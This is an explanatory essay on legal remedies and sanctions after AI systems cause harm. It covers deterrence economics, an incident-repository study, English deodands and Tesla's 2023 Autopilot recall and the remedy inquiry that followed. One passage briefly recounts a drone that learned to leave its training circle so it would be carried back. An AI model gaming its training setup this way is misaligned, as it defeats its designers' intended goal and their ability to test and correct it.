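# Remedies and sanctions after an AI system causes harm

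## What a remedy can act on when software causes harm

When an AI system injures someone, wrongly denies them a benefit or exposes their private data, a court or regulator can respond with a remedy, a sanction or both. A remedy is an order to stop, repair or compensate for a harm. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine or the loss of a permit. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes the law of remedies as answering a plaintiff's question "What do I get when I win?" The answer is less obvious for software than for most dangerous things. A court can end the danger from a vicious dog by ordering it killed, but a program may run in a hundred thousand cars at once, its maker may replace it overnight, and the company that wrote it is often not the company that runs it.

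### The model, its copies and the people around it

The most direct target of a remedy is the model itself. A modern AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. The weights are stored in a file, and a court or regulator can require a company to change or destroy them. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has ordered companies to delete models.

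Anyone who holds such a file can copy it, so a remedy can also target the copies. Lemley and Casey consider shutting down only the robot that hurt someone while others go on running the same code, and they dismiss the idea as illogical. By shutting down a robot, they mean destroying all of its underlying code. How feasible that is depends on who has the code. A hosted model runs only on the computers of its provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market, and the provider can change it or switch it off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but court orders generally bind only the parties to a case, not a stranger who has a copy.

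An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something, enforced by penalties for contempt) usually affects only future sales of an ordinary product. But connected products can be updated after they are sold, and Lemley and Casey cite intellectual property cases in which courts ordered makers to send out updates that deleted infringing functions from customers' devices. They see this as an advantage of software, but have a reservation about owners who took no part in the case and whose machines suddenly behave differently.

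A remedy can act on the service built around a model, such as an app, a website or a fleet of vehicles. A company can withdraw the service and keep the model's weights. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after Twitter users had taught it to post racist remarks. Such a step protects the public from the chatbot without destroying any code. The operator, meaning the company that runs the AI system, may also need permission to run it. A robotaxi firm, for example, needs a permit, which the issuing authority can suspend without changing the software.

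The remaining targets for a remedy are the company's money and its people. Fines, damages, dismissals and prosecutions can affect the software only through the later decisions of whoever controls it.

### Repair, incapacitation and deterrence

A remedy can repair, by correcting the system or compensating the victim. It can incapacitate, by making a repeat of the harm impossible regardless of what anyone wants to do. It can also deter, either by changing the later conduct of the party sanctioned (specific deterrence) or by influencing others who see the sanction imposed (general deterrence). One order may do several of these things. For example, revoking a driverless-car operator's permit takes its cars off the road and costs it revenue, which may deter both the operator and its competitors.

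The right size of an incapacitating sanction does not depend on how often the authorities catch offenders, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008) observe in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement. Their examples of incapacitation include the loss of a driver's licence and the loss of a firm's right to operate in a market. Suspending an operator's permit stops that operator equally well whether regulators catch one violator in fifty or one in two, whereas a deterrent has to be severe enough to make up for the violators who get away.

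A remedy's success depends on its reach (whether it got to every copy of the harmful software), its persistence (whether the harm stayed stopped) and its deterrence (whether the responsible party, or others like it, behaved differently afterwards). A remedy can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a fine reaches no copies but may still change how a whole industry tests its products. A developer can also delete a model completely and then train a similar one the following year.

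### The deterrence condition

Economists have a simple account of when a sanction deters. Polinsky and Shavell trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to a 1968 article by Gary Becker that revived the subject. Someone who considers a harmful act compares the gain with the expected sanction, which is the probability of being sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction. Writing G for the gain, p for the probability and S for the sanction, the act does not pay when

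p × S > G.

Suppose a company stands to gain $10 million by releasing a system without a legally required safety check, and it has a 10% chance of being sanctioned. The sanction must exceed $100 million to make the release unprofitable on average. A fine of $50 million is five times the gain, but its expected cost is only $5 million, which leaves the company with an expected profit of $5 million. The required sanction rises as the probability falls, so at 2% it would have to exceed $500 million.

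The textbook formula bases the fine on harm rather than gain. Polinsky and Shavell set the ideal fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that a company goes ahead only when its gain exceeds the harm it causes. This treats the fine as a price. Lemley and Casey contrast this view with one that treats a rule as a prohibition on conduct the authorities would stop outright if they could. If the aim is to prohibit the conduct, the sanction has to exceed the gain, however large the gain is.

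Errors raise the required sanction further. Let p now be the chance that a company comes under scrutiny, and suppose that 20% of guilty companies under scrutiny escape the sanction and 5% of innocent ones pay it. Both errors weaken deterrence, the second because it reduces what a company saves by obeying the law. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the expected sanction for disobeying then exceeds that for obeying by only 75% of p × S, so the sanction in the example must exceed about $133 million. Settlements also tend to weaken deterrence, because a company that settles presumably expects to do better than at trial.

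The condition assumes a company that cares about money and is indifferent to risk. It also depends on the odds managers believe they face, which may differ from the true odds. The gain is hard for an outsider to measure. Lemley and Casey note that a company may accept the risk of injuring people to reach a market first, and the value of that lead does not appear in its accounts. How closely real companies follow this calculation is a question for empirical studies of corporate deterrence.

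### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because it loses $30,000 either way. The company's assets therefore have to replace S in the deterrence condition whenever they are smaller. If the company in the example is worth $40 million, a fine of $100 million or even $1 billion has an expected cost of $4 million, well below the gain of $10 million. A fine could deter the company only if the chance of catching it rose above 25%.

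According to Shavell, parties with few assets take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care once they have started. His example of the first effect is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm regardless of fault, an injurer with very low assets takes no care. A negligence rule works somewhat better because a careful party escapes liability entirely, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful.

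He also reviews the possible answers, all of them imperfect:

- Compulsory liability insurance works if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, an insured company may take even less care than one with its own assets at stake. For AI, this turns on whether an insurer can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out companies that could never pay. It also keeps out some that could cover the expected losses though not the worst case. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, nonetheless finds that it may be the better choice where insurers cannot observe care.
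- Liability can extend to a parent company or another party that has money and some control over the injurer.
- Safety regulation applies before any harm occurs, and is only as good as the regulator's knowledge.
- Criminal liability, above all prison, threatens people who have no money to lose.

Incapacitation belongs beside these. An insolvent operator loses its permit as thoroughly as a rich one.

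Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from photographs it scraped from the internet, and people whose faces were in the database sued over privacy. According to Fortune (2024), the retired judge who mediated the case wrote that Clearview "did not have the funds to pay a multi-million-dollar judgment." The plaintiffs instead took a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million based on a January 2024 valuation of $225 million (Bloomberg Tax, *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case*, 2025). The judge who approved the deal acknowledged that the stake could shrink or grow with the company's performance.

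So the people who objected to Clearview's business now profit if it prospers. The settlement also did not stop the conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a bipartisan group of states backed objectors on appeal because the deal contained no injunction against using class members' biometric data. The settlement provided compensation of a sort, but no incapacitation and little obvious deterrence.

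### Whether machines change the problem

The discussion so far has assumed that the sanctioned party minds being sanctioned. Lemley and Casey argue that remedies designed to shape human behaviour "cannot be relied upon" when machines cause the harm. People fear prison and feel shame, and many obey the law simply because it is the law. A machine does what its code leads it to do, so a penalty influences it only if that code includes the penalty.

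They illustrate this with a red light. A programmer can write an absolute rule never to enter the junction on red. This rule works like an injunction, and it causes trouble when a truck is approaching too fast from behind. The programmer can instead assign running the light a penalty that the machine weighs against other penalties, so it will run the light whenever the benefit is large enough. Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" treats the law the same way, as only a list of consequences. A machine will not respond to a fine of any size if its calculation doesn't include money.

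Court orders raise a related difficulty because an injunction must spell out what the defendant has to do. A judge cannot simply order a car maker to obey the law or to avoid running over children. Lemley and Casey imagine an order to stop the car whenever the chance that a pedestrian is about to step into the junction exceeds 0.2%, but few judges would want to choose that number.

The obvious reply is that people still decide what the machine does, and Lemley and Casey largely concede it. They accept that society can bring robots into line by pricing, punishing or deterring the companies that design, train, own or operate them. The economics of enforcement points the same way. Polinsky and Shavell consider an employee who causes harm and cannot pay the fine. If the fine falls on the employee alone, employee and employer together escape part of it, and so it should fall on the employer. A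 piece of software, which owns nothing, is an extreme case of the same thing. (Whether AI models themselves respond to penalties is a separate question, and an experimental one.)

The argument survives only as a set of doubts about how well pressure on a company changes what its machine does. Designers, data suppliers, operators and owners may each expect another to pay for the harm, and a company that does not expect to pay has no reason to spend on prevention. Lemley and Casey also expect AI developers and owners to become judgment-proof more often as AI gets easier to build, which is a reason to look further up the supply chain for someone who can pay.

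Even a willing company may fail to get the behaviour it wants. In one reported case, engineers trained a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in, so the drone learned to leave the circle when it was near the edge. The threat of a fine would not have revealed this flaw beforehand, but it would have given the engineers a reason to test longer or keep the drone in the laboratory. People still make those decisions, even when the machine's behaviour surprises them. It therefore seems right to sanction those who make them, though doing so may not produce a safe machine.

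### What follows reported incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest count of what happens after AI causes harm. It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The researchers closely read 200 incidents that drew a substantial response, identified ten kinds of response, and grouped them under four goals. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to code the full set. An incident can appear in several rows.

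| Goal | Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51.04% |
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 95 | 8.96% |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 | 33.68% |
| Attribution | Start of legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Remedy | Punitive consequences | 114 | 10.75% |
| Remedy | Compensation | 65 | 6.13% |
| Reform | Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.42% |
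| Reform | Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.57% |
| Reform | Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.45% |
| Reform | Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.43% |

Statements were nearly five times as common as punitive consequences. Regulators and other government bodies imposed 101 of the 114 punitive consequences, while companies carried out most removals and recalls (97 of 121). Both categories are broad. Punitive consequences include the arrest of a Massachusetts man who used AI tools for cyberstalking and the firing of a German magazine editor over a fabricated interview, so not all 114 were penalties on AI companies. Removals and recalls include both the takedown of a single piece of content and the recall of 50,000 cars.

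The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain. The model matched human coders on actions 87% of the time in a sample of 200 incidents. A 13% error rate is large compared with categories that appear in about 11% of incidents. The gap between talk and punishment is far too wide for errors of that size to explain, but the order of punishment, recall and redesign could well be different.

The 10.75% rate from the repository cannot serve as the p in the deterrence condition. The repository draws mainly on news reports and, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, probably over-represents prominent cases. It omits harms that nobody noticed or reported, and counting those would lower the rate. Cases still before the courts when the data ended would raise it. The data also omit repairs that companies made without announcing them.

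There is even less data on whether the remedies worked. A recall that reached half the copies is counted the same as one that reached all of them. Xiao and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a discontinued feature stays retired, and that similar functions sometimes return in modified form. A list of incidents also can't show whether a sanction changed a company's conduct, because that would require following the company afterwards and comparing it with others that were not sanctioned.

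## Deodands, the forfeiture of objects that caused a death

For roughly 750 years, English law let the Crown take an animal or object that had killed someone, or its value in money, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. Lawyers called such a thing a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". Hockstad's *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England* describes a possible forerunner, an Anglo-Saxon custom in which the owner handed the thing to the victim's family to prevent a revenge killing. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, a few years after juries had begun to use them against railway companies.

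### The inquest and the rule about movement

The coroner, the official who investigated sudden deaths, began the procedure by summoning a jury of local people. The jurors heard how the victim had died and decided whether an animal or movable object had caused the death. If so, they valued the animal or object, and a sheriff or other local official had to answer to the Crown for that sum. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* recounts a case from medieval London in which a drunk man fell to his death from the top of a stair. The jury valued the stair at sixpence, and one of the city's sheriffs became responsible for the money. The king's almoner was supposed to spend the proceeds on charity, but the Crown had granted away many of its rights to them, so the money often went to a bishop, a town or the local lord of the manor.

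How much the owner lost depended on what had been moving. Lord Campbell, who led the campaign for abolition, explained the rule to the House of Lords in February 1845, as reported in Hansard, the parliamentary record. If a man climbing a stationary wagon fell from its wheel and died, only the wheel was forfeit. If the wagon was moving, the Crown could take the wagon, the horses and the load. If a man fell from his horse into a mill-race and died under the mill wheel, both the horse and the wheel were forfeit. Fixtures such as the door of a house were exempt. The owner's conduct was irrelevant. If someone took Campbell's sword without permission and killed a man with it, Campbell would lose the sword.

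Juries applied these rules loosely. *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) describes a jury of 1377 that spared a miller by forfeiting only the moving part of his mill, valued at 3 shillings. In 1386 a boy had a seizure, fell from a ship and hit his head on rocks, and the jury blamed the rocks, worth fourpence. Other juries were harsher. After a drunken sailor fell while climbing down from a mast in 1336, the jurors valued the rope at 10 shillings, more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they meant to punish the shipmaster for poor supervision. If so, jurors were setting valuations according to the owner's fault five centuries before the railways.

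### From the object to its price

Officials found it easier to collect an object's value than to seize the object, and payment became common. Historians disagree about whether the owner had a legal right to choose between paying and giving up the object. Some objects were still handed over. In 1837 Robert Cocking, a stuntman at Vauxhall Gardens in London, died when his parachute failed to open, and the parachute went to the Treasury. A fund for his widow obtained the right to the parachute, but she never collected it. According to Kirton-Darling, it was auctioned, and the buyers were probably the owners of Vauxhall Gardens.

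Deodands were a poor means of incapacitation, even when the object was actually forfeited. The Crown normally sold the object and the new owner could go on using it, whereas an order to delete an AI model is meant to destroy the model. An owner who paid the assessed value kept the object. Forfeiting one locomotive would also have had no effect on the other locomotives on the line or their drivers.

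The usual account is that deodands peaked in the 13th and 14th centuries, dwindled from the 16th and came back with the railways. The decline was uneven, since one historian has found valuable deodands in 18th-century Yorkshire. But many late awards were token sums. The local history *Thomas Preston's Inquest* (2013) records that in 1827 a jury at Warkworth set a deodand of 2 shillings and sixpence on a gun that had gone off and killed a man. The first recorded railway deodand, in April 1833, was £2 on a single wagon and its load of sand, after a train killed a girl.

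The sums then rose quickly. Kirton-Darling quotes an 1841 law magazine as saying that awards had risen the previous year from £500 to £800 and finally to £2,000. Some juries were open about their purpose. The Spectator reported that one jury placed £10 on a steam carriage that had crashed into a London shop, to show that it disapproved of such vehicles on common roads.

### The Harrow collision

The £2,000 award followed a collision near Harrow, on the London and Birmingham Railway, in late 1840. A driver had left his engine standing on the line with its stoker and gone to a public house to get refreshments for men clearing the track. Joseph Simpson, driving another engine towards it, had been warned to take care at Harrow. He saw a red light while travelling at about 25 miles an hour and shut off most, but not all, of his steam. The crash killed Simpson and another railwayman, William Dawson.

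The Spectator of 5 December 1840 reported the end of the inquest. Simpson's stoker testified that Simpson had ignored red signals before, and had once driven over a signal board set between the rails. After nearly three hours the jury returned a verdict of wilful murder against Simpson for Dawson's death and imposed a deodand of £2,000 on two engines and their tenders. The jury also criticised the directors for keeping a reckless driver and for issuing printed instructions to men who could not read. The agent of the local lord of the manor had come to the inquest to claim the money.

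Thomas Wakley, the coroner in the case, was also a member of Parliament, and in July 1846 he told the Commons about a £2,000 deodand on that railway. He did not mention Harrow, but the sum, the company and the complaint about a badly behaved employee all match. According to Hansard, Wakley expected a challenge and took unusual care over the inquisition, the formal record of the jury's findings. The Attorney General revised it, and a leading barrister then judged it sound and changed nothing, but the Court of Queen's Bench threw it out.

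Wakley did not give the court's reasons. One may have been that, by Campbell's account of the law, deodands did not apply where the death amounted to murder or manslaughter, and the Harrow jury had found murder. If so, the jury's penalty failed because the jury had found serious fault.

A year later, on Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. Heavy goods wagons crushed the passenger carriages against the engine, and nine people died. The inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000 and blamed the company for putting passengers so close to the engine. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the railway's engineer, testified that this was the safest place for them, because other trains sometimes ran into the back of luggage trains. A second inquest added £100 for a victim who died in hospital. The courts overturned both awards. The company paid hospital bills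 for the injured. Friends of the dead had asked the lord of the manor for a share of the deodand, but Kirton-Darling reports no sign in the company's accounts of a payment to him.

### Abolition and the Fatal Accidents Act

Bereaved families could hope for little besides a deodand. An injured passenger could sue a railway, but the claim ended if the passenger died. A newspaper report reproduced in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020) describes a verdict for a Dr Carpue, who was hurt in an accident near Haywards Heath that killed his servants. He could recover damages for his injuries, but the servants' families had no claim. Two months after the Sonning accident, a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to change the law. According to Hansard, the Attorney General replied that he knew of no such intention.

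Campbell wanted to close this gap when he abolished deodands. He told the Lords that he would not remove the old penalty unless families gained a right to sue, since railway directors and coach owners needed some reason to be careful. The Deodands Act received royal assent on 18 August 1846 and took effect on 1 September. Its preamble, reproduced in the Government of Western Australia's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, describes the old law as "unreasonable and inconvenient". The Fatal Accidents Act, often called Lord Campbell's Act, received royal assent on 26 August and let close relatives claim damages for a wrongful death.

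James Stuart Wortley opposed the change in the Commons, arguing that deodands were the only cheap and quick compensation available to the poor. The Attorney General answered that the amount of a deodand depended on the value of the object rather than the extent of the injury, and that a coroner's court was poorly suited to setting it. Hansard records that the House rejected Wortley's proposal for a committee by 51 votes to 6.

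Campbell gave an example of why the old rule could be called absurd: if a man fell to his death from a ship in a river, the owner could forfeit the ship and its cargo, but if he fell at sea, the owner lost nothing. Another serious complaint was procedural, that juries were punishing companies for negligence at hearings where the companies were not on trial. Campbell observed that juries had reversed the law by finding no deodand where the owner was blameless and imposing one where there was gross neglect.

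Others see the abolition as a favour to the railways. Butler writes that railway interests largely pushed it through because industrialists were tired of losing trains to juries that wanted to hold them accountable. Kirton-Darling stresses the loss to working people, who could serve on inquest juries and use the deodand to exert some power over a company at a hearing close to the place of death.

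This second interpretation fits the Deodands Act better than it fits the two Acts together. In April 1846 Campbell moved both bills at once and warned that railway companies would resist, though Hansard does not make clear which bill they disliked. He had heard that one company alone could muster eighty votes. The companies were already getting most large deodands quashed, so abolition saved them fairly little money. Damages could cost them much more. In a case reported in one of Charles Dickens's periodicals and reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, a company agreed to pay £7,300 to settle six claims from a single accident, including £3,000 for one dead man's widow and children. The total was more than three times the Harrow deodand.

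The new right was narrow, however. Families had to prove negligence and financial loss, and many could not afford to try. Courts held that workers accepted the risks of a job by taking it, so the families of the two men killed at Harrow would probably have received nothing under the Act either. Relatives of the Sonning passengers would have had a better chance. According to another article in Dickens Journals Online, a niece who depended entirely on her uncle could not claim for his death, however reckless the railway had been.

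### Whether deodands deterred anyone

The amount of a deodand did not have to reflect the harm or the fault. The Harrow jury set £2,000 for two deaths, or £1,000 each, while the first Sonning award came to about £111 for each of the nine dead. Basing the amount on harm would have made the Sonning deodand several times larger than Harrow's. If it had been based on fault, it would have depended on what each company should have done differently, and a careful company would have owed nothing. Strictly applied, the value rule also gave owners a small reason to use cheaper equipment, since a company with a better engine had more to forfeit. Juries could correct for this by adjusting their valuations, but this made the penalty harder to predict and easier to challenge in court.

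The oldest evidence that deodands had an effect comes from medieval shipping. In 1377 the Commons complained to the king that forfeitures had ruined shipowners and shrunk the fleet. A petition of 1381 blamed deodands for men's reluctance to build new vessels, and another in 1399 claimed that nobody dared build flat-bottomed boats for the Thames, which made food more expensive in London. The petitioners wanted relief and may well have exaggerated, but their complaint is plausible because care did not always protect an owner. In one case described by Butler, men drifting carelessly in a boat at night ran onto the cable of an anchored merchant ship and drowned. Officials seized the ship, though Parliament later released it. The surest way to avoid that risk was to stay out of shipping. Owners also fled with their property. In 1285 the Earl of Lincoln fled with a valuable horse that a jury had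 declared a deodand, and he ended up paying its value plus a fine.

The evidence on whether deodands made railway companies more careful is mostly opinion. Campbell conceded that the threat of one might have that effect. Wakley, who had presided over the Harrow inquest, told Campbell that he had found no benefit in the law. Lord Denman, a judge who had struck down an £800 deodand in 1842, called the law barbarous but also, in Hansard's report of May 1846, the only security then available against deaths from reckless conduct. All three supported abolition, and Denman was arguing for passing the compensation bill alongside it.

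The closest thing to a measurement of the deodand's effect on railway safety is a count of collisions in which one train or engine ran into another ahead of it on the same line. A report reproduced by The Victorian Web gives 17 in the eight months from August 1840 to April 1841 and five in the following nine months. The rate fell from about two a month to about one every two months, beginning shortly after the Harrow verdict. But the report does not attribute the fall to deodands, and the companies had other reasons to improve. Injured passengers could sue them, newspapers covered every serious accident, and customers could leave. After a fatal accident on the Eastern Counties Railway in 1840, The Spectator reported hearing that three coaches that had been travelling part of their route by rail had gone back to the road. A useful test would compare companies that faced large deodands with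 similar companies that did not, and would require data on how many of the awards were paid.

The awards themselves probably deterred little. In terms of the deterrence condition, a £2,000 penalty that the company can expect to have quashed has an expected cost close to zero. A juror in the Eastern Counties case had heard that the company did not intend to pay a shilling. The threat of a deodand may have had more effect than an award, because a bargain struck at the inquest left no award for the Queen's Bench to quash. In 1833 a jury apparently persuaded a shipowner to support a dead man's widow by threatening to impose a deodand, and a few juries bargained for safety improvements in the same way.

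### Civil forfeiture in the United States

Some US lawyers trace civil forfeiture back to the deodand. In civil forfeiture, the government takes property such as a car or cash because of its connection with a crime, often without convicting the owner. It resembles the deodand in that the case is formally against the property, but it is less clear whether it descends from the deodand. The Tennessee Supreme Court held in 1916 that the deodand had always been too repugnant to American ideas of justice to enter the country's common law. Hockstad thinks the court was wrong and cites an 1844 decision of the US Supreme Court about the brig *Malek Adhel* and its cargo.

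A deodand followed a death, usually an accidental one, and according to Campbell the law did not apply if the death was a crime. Modern civil forfeiture requires a statute and a link to an offence, but not a death. It would therefore generally not cover a dangerous machine whose owner has broken no law, although a medieval jury could have declared the same machine a deodand.

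## Tesla's Autopilot recall and repair by remote update

US vehicle recall law requires a manufacturer to fix a dangerous car at its own expense, even if nobody has committed an offence, and the owner keeps the car. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because they did too little to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was steering. Tesla sent the repair to the cars as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked.

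### How a US vehicle recall works

In a recall, a maker notifies owners of a defect and repairs, replaces or takes back the product. Under the federal Vehicle Safety Act, a fault in a car's design, construction or performance is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one, even if the car violates no specific technical standard. In a 1975 case about broken wheels on General Motors pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that failures could count as evidence of a defect even when owners had abused the vehicle, as long as the abuse was reasonably foreseeable.

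Car makers in the US do not need government approval before they sell a new model, so the law depends heavily on what they report afterwards. A maker that determines its cars have a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within five working days. It must normally write to owners within 60 days of that report, and the remedy must be free unless the vehicle is more than 15 years old. The law lets the maker choose whether to repair, replace or refund, and the maker designs the repair.

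If a maker does not act, NHTSA can investigate, first in a preliminary evaluation and then in a more thorough engineering analysis. If the maker still refuses a recall, a panel then considers whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. The agency must hear the maker's side before issuing an order. The maker can then fight the order in court, where the government must prove the defect.

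If the agency tried to force a recall, it could spend years in litigation while the cars stayed unrepaired, and the maker would risk an official finding that accident victims could use against it. Nearly all recalls are therefore formally voluntary, including those that follow a long investigation.

A further difficulty is that remote updates let a maker change every car on the road without declaring a defect. Teslarati reported on a letter in which NHTSA asked Tesla to file a recall for an Autopilot update it had already sent out, or to give technical or legal grounds for not doing so. Teslarati defended the update as a proactive improvement rather than a response to a defect. The distinction matters because a recall, unlike an ordinary update, obliges the maker to notify owners and report how many cars it has repaired.

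### The crash investigation

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise both at all times. NHTSA began its investigation in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. It moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes.

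NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the investigation, explains that the agency set aside 489 of the 956 crashes because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions. The other 111 left it after the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer, usually by turning the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. Thirteen of the crashes killed a total of 14 people, all in collisions with something in the car's path.

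The timing of these collisions is the best evidence that drivers were not watching the road. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten seconds in 19. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, which suggests the checks were too weak.

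NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an outlier. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency objected to the name as well, because "Autopilot" may lead drivers to expect more than the system can do.

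### The defect and the update

NHTSA and Tesla discussed the agency's tentative conclusions and Tesla's proposed software changes for seven weeks in late 2023. Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December and filed it on 12 December, the last day the five-day rule allowed. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla wrote that it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

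Tesla defined the defect narrowly, writing that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". This definition covers how the car supervises its driver, not how it steers or what it can detect. Tesla estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled cars had the defect.

The company's position is that the driver operates the car and is responsible for it whenever Autosteer is on. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, describes the cars as safe to drive and makes clear that the recall does not disable Autosteer. (Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, recalling an AI system means getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it.)

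NHTSA later divided the remedy into five parts in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla:

- A new optional setting lets the driver start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who overrides the steering by accident also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realise that Autosteer is off.
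- The car applies stricter attention checks as it approaches traffic controls, such as traffic lights, away from highways.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- A driver whose inattention forces Autopilot off three or five times, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera, loses the use of it for a week.
- In the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention warning appears in larger type and higher on the screen.

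The week's suspension is a small sanction that prevents the driver from misusing the feature for seven days and may deter misuse after that. None of the five changes made the car better at detecting a stopped fire engine.

### How many cars the update reached

Tesla's figures for another recall allow a rough comparison with repairs that software cannot make. In 2023 the company recalled 137 cars because the steering wheel could come off its column. The table measures progress in each recall from the date owner notification began. The Autopilot figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), and the steering wheel figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V385* (2025).

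| Time since owner notification began | Autopilot, by remote update | Steering wheel, by physical repair |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 months | 97.6% | 65.0% |
| About 23 months | 98.8% | 76.6% |

The steering-wheel recall covered only 137 cars, and the Autopilot update had a two-month head start because Tesla began sending it before the letters were due. Even so, the difference is large, especially since a loose steering wheel would seem to give owners a strong reason to visit a garage. Tesla had dealt with all 137 cars by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 23V385* (2026).

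The remote repair reached cars gradually. Tesla sent it first to cars with newer hardware and a cabin camera, and owners could choose when to install it. At the end of March 2024, three and a half months after the first updates, about 209,000 cars still did not have it. By the end of 2025 the number had fallen to 23,728. Some of those cars may no longer exist, because Tesla's report that none of the two million had been scrapped, stolen or exported is implausible.

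The count of repaired cars also overstates how much of the remedy is in use. On cars updated in the field, the single-pull setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. A car could therefore count as repaired while the only change aimed at drivers who switch off Autosteer by accident was inactive. The recall did not apply outside the US and Canada.

### The inquiry into the remedy

NHTSA closed its crash investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the remedy the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the reasons for the inquiry: crashes of updated cars, the results of the agency's own tests, the optional setting, and later updates that Tesla had left out of the recall.

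The agency had identified 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. Its opening report lists no injuries in these crashes, which included all three types from the original investigation in almost the same proportions.

| Type of crash | Original investigation | Cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in the car's path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Left the road in slippery conditions | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
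| Left the road after Autosteer was overridden | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

A remedy that mainly kept drivers' eyes on the road should have reduced the first type of crash more than the second, in which the car loses grip and leaves the lane almost at once. There is no sign of that in these 20 crashes, but they are too few to rule it out. An update that cut every type by the same percentage would also leave the proportions unchanged.

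NHTSA's test is more damaging to Tesla's case. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in how the sequence of driver warnings began. They also found that a driver could turn the single-pull setting on or off while the car was moving. Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot, and NHTSA wanted to know why. A manufacturer can change a remote repair again after the regulator has seen it, which is unlikely with a physical part such as a new steering-wheel bolt.

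The updates outside the recall concerned crashes on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both with Tesla before the recall. The law required Tesla to declare any safety defect that these updates corrected, and the agency asked the company to justify not declaring one.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with. He warned that other car makers would start issuing inadequate remedies unless NHTSA responded forcefully. This warning about general deterrence is plausible because sending software to two million cars costs far less than repairing them in garages, and a recall does not itself carry a fine. Apart from any fall in its share price, a maker whose first remedy fails may lose little more than the cost of writing a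 second.

Most of Tesla's side of the inquiry is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company claimed confidentiality for its entire first response, so no public version exists. In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week, until 4 September, to send attachments to its answer about the updates left out of the recall. No closing report appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the inquiry is probably still open, more than two and a half years after it began. NHTSA could hold a hearing on whether the remedy meets the Act's requirements and order specific changes if the remedy does not, but there is no sign that it has done so.

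### Judging a repair by its effect on crashes

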